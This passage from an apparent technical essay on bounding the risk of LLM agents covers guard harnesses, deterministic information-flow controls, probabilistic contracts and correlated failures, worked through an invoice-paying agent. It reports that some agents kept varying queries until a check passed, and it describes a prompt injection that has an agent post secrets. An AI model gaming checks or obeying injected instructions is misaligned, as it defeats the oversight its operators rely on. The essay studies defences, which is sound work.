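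In Dip and colleagues' main benchmark, an agent must count how many of 400 catalogue records match two or three conditions. The test server introduces one of six kinds of fault, which persists if the agent asks again. The researchers ran seven open-weight models on 36 questions, twice for each fault.

The SilentGuard system checks each count with extra queries. Suppose an agent asks how many unpaid invoices come from Hartley Supplies. The number from Hartley Supplies plus the number from everyone else must equal the total number unpaid. If 40 invoices are unpaid and the service ignores the supplier filter, it returns 40 for both. The two counts add up to 80 instead of 40, so at least one is wrong. SilentGuard repeats a failed check once. If the count fails again, the harness withholds it from the model. The harness accepts only counts that pass, and otherwise reports that the answer cannot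 be determined.

| Treatment of a suspect count | Wrong answers, average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 74.0% | 32% to 87% |
| Harness warns the model | 70.1% | 19% to 87% |
| Harness warns the model and allows "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0% to 59% |
| Harness withholds the count | 1.7% | 0% to 3.7% |

With no fault present, the agents answered 84.9% of questions correctly both without a guard and with SilentGuard.

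In a further experiment, Dip and colleagues had a language model judge each result and found that reliable results needed both evidence of the fault and a harness that acted on it. Without the extra queries, the judge barely helped. 71.7% of answers were wrong when it only advised the agent, and 70.8% were wrong when the harness blocked whatever it flagged. When the judge had the queries' results, 71.2% of answers were wrong with advice alone and 6.1% with blocking. When the judge only gave advice, the agents still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of flagged runs.

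A warning's effect also varied among three newer models. It cut the rate of wrong answers from 89.4% to 11.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol but only from 62.3% to 53.9% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and the rate rose from 59.0% to 63.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna. SilentGuard kept the rate at or below 1.4% for all three. Dip and colleagues ran these models on a company platform whose logs they can't release, so outsiders can't check the counts.

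The harness accepts only counts that pass the check, whatever model is used. Accepted counts can still be wrong, because some faults leave the sums consistent. Dip and colleagues wrote six new kinds of fault after freezing the method and tested the harness on them without a model. Wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and all the remaining errors came from faults that the check could not detect.

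Results also depend on how the defence is enforced. In a variant that rejected the failed count but left it visible, the rate of wrong answers ranged from 0.5% to 24.8% across models, because some agents kept sending different queries until one passed.

SilentGuard's safety comes mostly from declining to answer. When a fault was present, it reduced correct answers from 16.4% to 2.4%. If a quarter of the questions involved a fault, an agent with SilentGuard would answer 67% of all questions and get 3.3% of those answers wrong, while an unguarded agent would answer 90% and get 24.6% of those wrong.

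### Must the guarantee be deterministic?

Microsoft offers FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework. According to its documentation, defensive prompts fail because they are only heuristics. In the documentation's example, an agent sorts bug reports on a public website, and one report contains hidden instructions to read a file of secrets and post the contents. FIDES lets the agent read the file but labels the contents private, then blocks the agent from posting them in a public comment. The documentation says this guarantee is deterministic because the model only proposes actions and the framework determines which are allowed.

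Balunović, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees*, also argue that best-effort defences are not enough for a security problem that requires strict guarantees. In a small demonstration with five customer comments, a detector flagged a harmless comment and missed the only one containing an attack. Their analyser checks the agent's trace against written rules before each tool call.

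This argument, like the earlier objection to a monitor that is right only 99% of the time, is strongest against an attacker who can keep trying, because repeated attempts don't help against a rule that always blocks the action.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, prefer yes-or-no certificates where they are achievable, but argue that one for a whole agent is ill-defined, because the same instruction can produce different plans and the agent observes its environment imperfectly. They propose separate checks on the plan, the conditions and the execution, with a probability attached to each. Their example is a care robot that must visit three rooms, bring water if needed and not disturb residents at rest. The robot is safe only if its plan reflects what the caregiver meant, and no program can decide that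 for every possible plan.

Some yes-or-no claims about a whole agent are clear and provable, so it is too strong to call them all "ill-defined". The daily cap is one example, given the assumptions about the bank. The claim that every run pays the right supplier is equally clear but cannot be proved, so a useful claim has to state the rate at which runs pay the right supplier.

Microsoft and Balunović and colleagues are right to want deterministic guarantees about whether data with a given label can reach a given tool, or whether a trace breaks a written rule. Code can decide these questions in every run, so accepting a failure rate would needlessly give an attacker an opening. Bensalem and colleagues are right to use probabilistic guarantees for any claim that depends on what the user meant or whether the agent's picture of the world was accurate. Their design also includes a deterministic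 check on conditions, which gives a yes-or-no verdict each time. They use probability to describe how well the guarantee holds across many situations.

Deterministic rules can also contain probabilistic parts. Invariant Labs' *Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* (2024), a summary of the same work, calls an agent provably secure if it satisfies the rules of a given policy. One rule in the paper restricts emails after the agent has read personal information, which a detector has to recognise. The analyser can enforce this rule perfectly and still allow a restricted email if the detector misses a name. The proof covers only what the detector flags, and the detector's miss rate has to be measured by testing.

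### What a success rate can say about a theorem

A worst-case theorem covers every possible model output, so no number of resisted attacks can prove it. A perfect score also doesn't show that a system has working checks. In the 47 harder combinations, CaMeL with GPT-5.2 resisted the attacks in all 141 runs with its checks off and in all 134 completed runs with them on.

Benchmarks can also miss real flaws in a defence. Garby and colleagues found two by studying CaMeL's code:

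- Inserting an untrusted value into a string of text made the value count as trusted.
- CaMeL raised a variable's label only if the program actually assigned to the variable, so an assignment that a secret caused the program to skip could reveal the secret without a label.

Yet no attack succeeded in the 588 completed runs with CaMeL's checks on, because AgentDojo's attacks were not written to exploit these flaws. Proving noninterference rules out this class of flaw in LLMbda's interpreter.

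A successful attack doesn't necessarily refute a theorem. The attacks on Randori fell outside the theorem's conditions, and the apparent successes against FIDES were scoring errors in AgentDojo. If an attack broke the guarantee in a run that seemed to meet every condition, then an assumption was false, the software didn't match the proof, or the proof was wrong. A successful attack is therefore worth investigating even when it barely changes the measured success rate.

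Benchmarks are more informative about what a theorem leaves open, such as how many tasks the agent completes, how often its programs use `endorse` and how many approvals it needs. They can also test a theorem's assumptions if the attacks are chosen for that purpose. For the invoice agent, a useful test would put hostile text in a source the developers might have forgotten to label, such as the supplier directory or the bank's reply to an earlier payment.

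## How can proofs and measured rates be combined in one bound?

A proof about the scaffold and a measured error rate for the model can support the same claim. Suppose a theorem guarantees that a run is harmless whenever an assumption A holds and the model avoids some behaviour B. In every harmful run, either A failed or B occurred, so

Pr[harm] ≤ Pr[A fails] + Pr[B occurs].

This additive bound holds no matter how the two events are related. The true chance of harm is lower than the bound if the events sometimes happen together or don't always cause harm.

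For the invoice agent, A could be "the bank pays exactly what the scaffold orders" and B "the model names the wrong approved payee". If A holds and B doesn't occur, every payment goes to the supplier that sent the invoice. The company can measure B against a simulated bank that never makes a mistake, because the term for A already covers every run in which the real bank makes one.

The error levels of the two estimates add as well. The sum can be too low only if at least one estimate is too low, so two 95% upper bounds give a total with only 90% confidence. To get 95%, the company has to divide the 5% error allowance between the two bounds.

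Suppose the company's bank statements cover 20,000 past orders, all carried out exactly, and none of its 2,995 test runs contained a wrong payee. With one payment per run and the 5% allowance split evenly between the two estimates, the bounds are 0.018% for the bank and 0.123% for the model, or 0.14% in total. Giving 1% to the bank and 4% to the model lowers the total to 0.13%, because the smaller sample benefits more from a larger share. The company has to fix the split before it sees the results.

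The same rule works for any number of terms, so a company can add up the terms for each clause of a safety claim. A calibrated gate can supply one of the terms, but its conformal bound holds on average over calibration sets and has no confidence level of its own.

Event B has to cover everything the agent might try. For the travel contract of Ciliberto and colleagues, the theorem guarantees only that every booked hotel meets the expert's minimum rating. The chance of booking an unsuitable hotel is at most the chance that one of the theorem's four assumptions fails, plus the chance that the expert overrates at least one unsuitable hotel that the agent submits. If the expert overrates 1 unsuitable hotel in 100 and the agent submits 50 of them, the chance that at least one gets through is about 40%, assuming independent errors. The measured term therefore depends on how many hotels this agent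 submits, even though the theorem holds for any sequence of requests.

### What the invoice company could lose

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the bank always does what the scaffold orders. The 2,995 clean tests then put the rate of wrong payments at no more than 1 in 1,000 runs, with 95% confidence. Each run pays at most £100, so the expected loss over 200 runs is at most

200 × 0.001 × £100 = £20 a day.

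If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one wrong payment in a day is at most 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Without independence, it is at most 20%, the sum of the 0.1% bounds for the 200 runs. These figures hold only under test conditions.

The £20 figure is cautious because the agent can pay all 200 invoices within the daily cap only if they average £10 or less. If its mistakes were unrelated to invoice size, the expected loss would be at most 0.1% of £2,000, or £2 a day. The company can't rely on this lower figure, because the agent might make mistakes more often on large invoices.

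The proof bounds the loss at £2,000 a day, because the cap applies whatever the model does. The tests bound how often wrong payments happen.

The proof and the measured rate together also bound the chance of losing the full £2,000 in a day. If the expected loss is at most £20, that chance is at most 20/2,000, or 1%, by Markov's inequality. If the runs were independent, the chance of twenty wrong payments in one day would be below 1 in 10³⁰. But if the agents share a memory, one bad note could cause all twenty. The 1% bound holds however the runs depend on each other, provided the measured rate of 1 in 1,000 includes runs that read such notes.

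The cap matters most on days when test conditions don't apply, for example because an attacker has started sending invoices. If a share ε of days are like this, and each loses the full £2,000 the cap allows, the expected loss is at most £20 + ε × £2,000 a day. Without the cap, the worst day would cost £20,000.

| Share of days outside test conditions | Expected daily loss with the cap, at most | Without the cap, at most |
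|---|---|---|
| 0% | £20 | £20 |
| 1% | £40 | £220 |
| 10% | £220 | £2,020 |

The tests give no information about ε, though a lower cap reduces the loss if the guess for ε is wrong. But if the cap is too low, the scaffold refuses legitimate payments.

### Contracts that hold with some probability

Engineers often write claims of this form as assume-guarantee contracts. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that handles refunds. The assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorization information, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit.

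A run satisfies a contract if the assumption fails or the guarantee holds. A run in which the policy service is down therefore satisfies the contract even if the agent refunds too much. If the agent satisfies the contract with probability α, then

Pr[guarantee fails] ≤ (1 − α) + Pr[assumption fails],

which is the additive bound again. A contract that holds 99.9% of the time is weak evidence of safety if the assumption often fails.

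Delahaye, Caillaud and Legay developed a theory of probabilistic contracts in 2010 and 2011 for systems that mix random behaviour with free choices, and Bensalem and colleagues build on it. In a chain of two components, the first component's guarantee supplies the second's assumption. If the components satisfy their contracts with probabilities α and β, both contracts hold with probability at least α + β − 1. For example, probabilities of 99.9% and 99.8% give a lower bound of 99.7%.

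*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adapts contracts to language-model agents. A contract has preconditions, rules about states, rules about actions and a recovery mechanism. The rules can be hard or soft. A single violation of a hard rule, such as a spending limit, breaches the contract. An agent may briefly break a soft rule, such as keeping a professional tone, if it recovers in time.

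An agent *(p, δ, k)-satisfies* a contract over a session if two conditions hold, given that the preconditions do:

- With probability at least p, it never breaks a hard rule.
- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft rules it satisfies drops below 1 − δ, the share returns to that level within k steps.

Here δ is a tolerance. Bensalem and colleagues describe it as a confidence level, which would change the meaning of the definition.

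In this framework, even a "hard" rule has a probability p of being satisfied. Under its assumptions, the scaffold's proof gives p = 1 for the daily cap with any model, while other hard rules need a measured p. In Bhardwaj's tests of seven models over 1,980 sessions, compliance with hard rules ranged from 88% to 100%.

Bhardwaj also calculates how much recovery helps. If an agent complies at each step with probability 0.99, it gets through 100 steps without a violation 37% of the time. If a recovery mechanism repairs 95% of violations, the chance that none goes unrepaired is at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 95%. This linear formula is only a lower bound, so it doesn't support Bhardwaj's conclusion that recovery turns exponential decay into linear decay. If steps are independent, as the calculation assumes, the exact chance after n steps is 0.9995ⁿ, which also decays exponentially. After 2,000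 steps the linear bound is zero and the exact chance is 37%. Recovery helps because it cuts the rate of lasting violations from 1 in 100 steps to 1 in 2,000. It doesn't help with a payment that the company can't get back.

Another of Bhardwaj's theorems concerns drift, a score from 0 to 1 for how far an agent has moved from its contract and its usual behaviour. The theorem models drift as a random process with growth rate α and recovery rate γ, so its long-run average is α/γ. This average is below 1 when γ exceeds α, but the score cannot exceed 1 by definition, so a useful contract needs a ratio far below 1.

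### Four bounds for three layers

The care robot of Bensalem and colleagues is safe only if all three layers of checks (plan, conditions and execution) do their job. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the chances that they do, and F₁, F₂ and F₃ the events that they fail. Bensalem and colleagues use illustrative values of 95%, 90% and 92%, and give four formulas that need increasing amounts of information:

| What the tester knows | Formula for the chance that all three layers work | Value |
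|---|---|---|
| Each layer's success rate | p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2 | 77.0% |
| Also how often each pair fails together (2% for every pair) | Previous line + Pr[F₁ and F₂] + Pr[F₁ and F₃] + Pr[F₂ and F₃] | 83.0% |
| Also how often all three fail together (0.4%) | Previous line − Pr[all three fail] | 82.6% |
| Each layer's success rate when the earlier layers have worked (94% and 96%) | p₁ × Pr[2 works, given 1 works] × Pr[3 works, given 1 and 2 work] | 85.7% |

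The top line is the additive bound, based on the failure rates of 5%, 10% and 8%, which add up to 23%. It is a valid lower bound however the layers depend on each other.

Bensalem and colleagues also present the pairwise formula as a lower bound, but it is an upper bound, because the exact chance is the pairwise figure minus the chance that all three layers fail together. With their own numbers, the pairwise figure is 83.0% and the exact chance is 82.6%. All three layers can't fail together more often than any pair does, so a tester can get a valid lower bound from the pairs by subtracting 2 percentage points from the pairwise figure, which gives 81.0%.

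The last two formulas are both exact, so they give different results only because the example's inputs are inconsistent. If the plan and conditions layers fail together in 2% of runs, both work in 87% of runs. The conditions layer then works in 87/95, or 91.6%, of the runs in which the plan layer works, not 94%. The execution layer works in 94.9% of the runs in which the other two work. Multiplying 95%, 91.6% and 94.9% again gives 82.6%. A tester who relied on 85.7% would estimate the failure rate at 14.3% instead of 17.4%.

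The chain rule is still the most natural way to organise the evidence. Each factor describes how one layer performs on the inputs it receives, so a plan check that removes difficult cases improves the figures for later layers. If a proof covers a layer, that layer's failure rate becomes the chance that the proof's assumptions fail.

Testing each layer separately can take more tests than testing the whole system, though. To show that three layers together fail in at most 1 run in 1,000, a company could allow each layer a third of that rate and a third of the 5% error allowance. It would need about 12,300 clean tests of each layer, compared with 2,995 clean runs of the complete system. Separate tests make sense when the company can't run the layers together, or when it wants to replace one layer without testing the others again.

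### When correlation helps and when it hurts

Bensalem and colleagues warn that when layers fail together more often, the pairwise figure rises even though the true risk increases. This is wrong for a system that needs every layer to work, as long as each layer's own failure rate stays the same, because overlapping failures leave more runs with no failure. The warning would apply if the layers backed each other up.

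Take two components that each fail 1% of the time. The table gives the failure rate of the whole system:

| System | Independent failures | Failures always coincide | Failures never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both components | 1.99% | 1% | 2% |
| Needs only one, with the other as a backup | 0.01% | 1% | 0% |

If two components fail at rates f₁ and f₂, both fail with probability f₁f₂ + c, where c is the covariance of the two failures. At least one fails with probability f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ − c. Positive correlation makes c positive, which lowers the failure rate of a system that needs both components and raises that of a system where one component backs up the other.

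Assuming that failures are independent is cautious for a system that needs every component, provided the failures aren't negatively correlated. It barely improves on the additive bound when failures are rare. If four components each fail in 1 run in 1,000, their combined failure rate is at most 0.4% by the additive bound and 0.3994% under independence, so a company can use the additive bound instead. For a system with a backup, assuming independence can make the system look a hundred times safer than it is.

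The composition rule in Bhardwaj's earlier paper multiplies the agents' success rates by the chance of a good handoff. It assumes that, once the handoff is good, the next agent's success doesn't depend on what the previous agent did. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tests this assumption.

In the main experiment, one agent handed its work to another on 18,000 short retail and finance tasks, 6,000 for each of three pairs of models. Ordinary code scored the results. When both agents ran the same model, mistral-small-24b, both failed in 90.0% of the tasks in which at least one failed. Each agent succeeded about 61% of the time, so that share would have been about 24% if their failures had been independent.

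These figures imply that both agents succeeded in about 59% of tasks, while multiplying their success rates gives 37%. Both failed in about 37% of tasks, while multiplying their failure rates gives 15%. Assuming independence therefore underestimated how often both agents would succeed and overestimated how often one would succeed when the other failed. Some of the overlap may come from the handoff, since a wrong result from one agent may cause the other to fail.

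Giving the second agent a different model reduced the correlation significantly. Choosing that model from a different company did not reduce it significantly further, although the researchers had predicted it would. The correlation was strong in every measurement, with coefficients from 0.58 to 0.92.

Suppose the invoice company adds a second model to review each payment, and each model confuses the two Hartleys on 1% of invoices. If their mistakes overlapped as much as in the experiment, both would be wrong on about 0.95% of invoices, instead of the 0.01% expected if their mistakes were independent. The experiment measured frequent failures, so rare ones might overlap less. To claim 0.01%, the company would have to run both models on each of about 30,000 invoices and find no joint failure.

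### Certifying a chain without assuming independence

The additive bound becomes useless when components fail often. Four agents that each succeed 75% of the time could all succeed together as rarely as never, because their failure rates add up to 100%. Bhardwaj and colleagues get a better floor by measuring how often the agents succeed together:

1. Run the agents on the same tasks, and record which of them succeed on each.
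2. Compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for each agent's success rate and for each pair's rate of joint success. Four agents give ten intervals, which share the error allowance.
3. Among all the ways the successes could be distributed that fit every interval, find the one with the lowest chance that all the agents succeed.

The result is a valid lower confidence bound if the tasks are independent draws from one distribution, no matter how the agents depend on each other.

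For example, suppose three agents each succeed on 60% of tasks, and each pair succeeds together on 46.5%. The tasks on which agents 1 and 2 both succeed, and those on which agents 1 and 3 both succeed, all lie within the 60% on which agent 1 succeeds. The two groups must therefore overlap on at least 46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33% of all tasks. All three agents succeed on that overlap, so the floor on their joint success rate is 33%. The rate can't exceed 46.5%, the rate for a pair.

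A common shortcut is to fit a statistical model of the dependence. For this example, the standard model gives 39.2%, but a different pattern of dependence with exactly the same rates for single agents and pairs gives 33%. If that pattern is the true one, more data shrinks the confidence interval around 39.2% until it excludes the true value, 33%. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore use the fitted model only as a diagnostic.

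In one experiment with four agents and 717 tasks, the lower bound on the chain's success rate was 24.6% using the success rates of single agents and pairs. Adding the joint success rates of every group of three agents raised it to 41.2%. Both figures are much too low for a chain that handles payments. The method is better suited to judging whether a chain of unreliable agents is good enough to use at all. If a company can run the complete chain, Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend counting its successes directly instead of reconstructing the rate from smaller groups of agents.

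They also offer a certificate that a company can check after every run, based on the same kind of evidence ratio as Wald's test. It remains valid when runs depend on each other, provided that, if the system is no better than the target, the next run's chance of success never rises above the target, whatever has happened so far. Once issued, the certificate is permanent, and in a test of the software it remained in place through 340 consecutive failures. This is consistent with the statistical guarantee, which limits the chance of ever issuing a false certificate, so a company also needs a separate rule for stopping an agent that has got worse.

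### A measured component and one that may be perfect

A particular proof is either wrong or not, so tests can't measure the probability that it is wrong. Littlewood's calculation for a tested safety system with a simple backup, described earlier, uses this kind of probability, and Littlewood and Rushby give the general argument. Let f be the main system's measured failure rate and q the probability that the backup is imperfect, meaning that it could fail.

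Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, set out the argument and extend it to systems that must meet deadlines. The whole system fails only if both parts fail, and a part that fails is not perfect. So

Pr[both fail] ≤ Pr[main fails and backup imperfect] = Pr[main fails, given backup imperfect] × q = f × q.

The last step assumes that the backup's imperfection is independent of the main system's failures. Whether the backup is flawed doesn't depend on the input, so if engineers already know the main system's failure rate f, learning that the backup is flawed doesn't help them predict whether the main system will fail on the next input.

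The result is cautious because it assumes that an imperfect backup fails whenever the main system does. Burns and Littlewood acknowledge that this may be very pessimistic.

But engineers don't know f and q exactly, and their uncertainty about the two can be linked. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that a careful team built the system, with f = 1 in 10,000 and q = 1 in 1,000, and a 10% chance that a careless team did, with f = 1 in 100 and q = 1 in 10. Multiplying the average f by the average q gives about 1 in 84,000. The correct figure is the average of f × q, which is about 1 in 10,000, more than eight times higher. Burns and Littlewood argue that this link doesn't exist for deadlines, because engineers use timing measurements for the main system and mathematical analysis for the backup, and the two methods share no assumptions.

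They also list ways a proof about a real system can fail. The model of the hardware may be inaccurate, the theory may have a flaw, the analysis tool may have a bug, or engineers may misapply it. For example, a 1994 proof about the timing of messages on the CAN bus, a network used in cars, had a flaw that was not found until 2007. By then, manufacturers had relied on the analysis for at least 20 million cars. Burns and Littlewood concluded that the flaw would not have caused any missed deadlines. For a simple system with good tools and thorough testing, they think it is reasonable to put q below 1 in 1,000.

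In the invoice agent, the model plays the part of the measured component and the scaffold's payee check the part of the component that may be perfect. A payment to an unapproved payee happens only if the model requests one and the check lets it through. If the model makes such a request in 1 run in 1,000, and the check has a flaw with probability 1 in 100, the product is 1 in 100,000 per run. (The argument can't help with the wrong approved payee, because the check doesn't try to catch that error.)

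But the independence step is much weaker here. The scaffold's replies go back into the model's prompt, so a flaw in the check can change what the model does. Suppose the check wrongly refuses any payee whose name contains an ampersand and accepts unapproved names that end with a space. After a refusal, the model might try other versions of the name until one passes. Dip and colleagues saw agents do something similar when a failed count stayed visible to them. If the model makes a bad request in 1 run in 10 when the check is flawed, the bound rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000.

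The company can restore much of the independence by ending the run at the first refusal, so that the model cannot react to it. It can also measure the model's rate of bad requests against deliberately broken checks and use the highest result, although this covers only the faults that somebody thought to plant. Neither measure stops an attacker who knows about a flaw and sends invoices designed to exploit it. The assessor's uncertainty about the checking code may also be linked to their uncertainty about the agent. If the same language model wrote the code and runs the agent, the names that the code mishandles may be the ones that the agent gets wrong.

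If independence fails completely, the chance of an unapproved payment is still at most q, or 1 in 100. This limit applies to the whole deployment, because the check either has a flaw or doesn't. Even under independence, the per-run rate of one unapproved payment in 100,000 is easy to misread. At 73,000 runs a year, it gives an average of 0.73 unapproved payments a year, but that average combines a 99% chance of none with a 1% chance that the check is flawed and could let through about 73 in a year.
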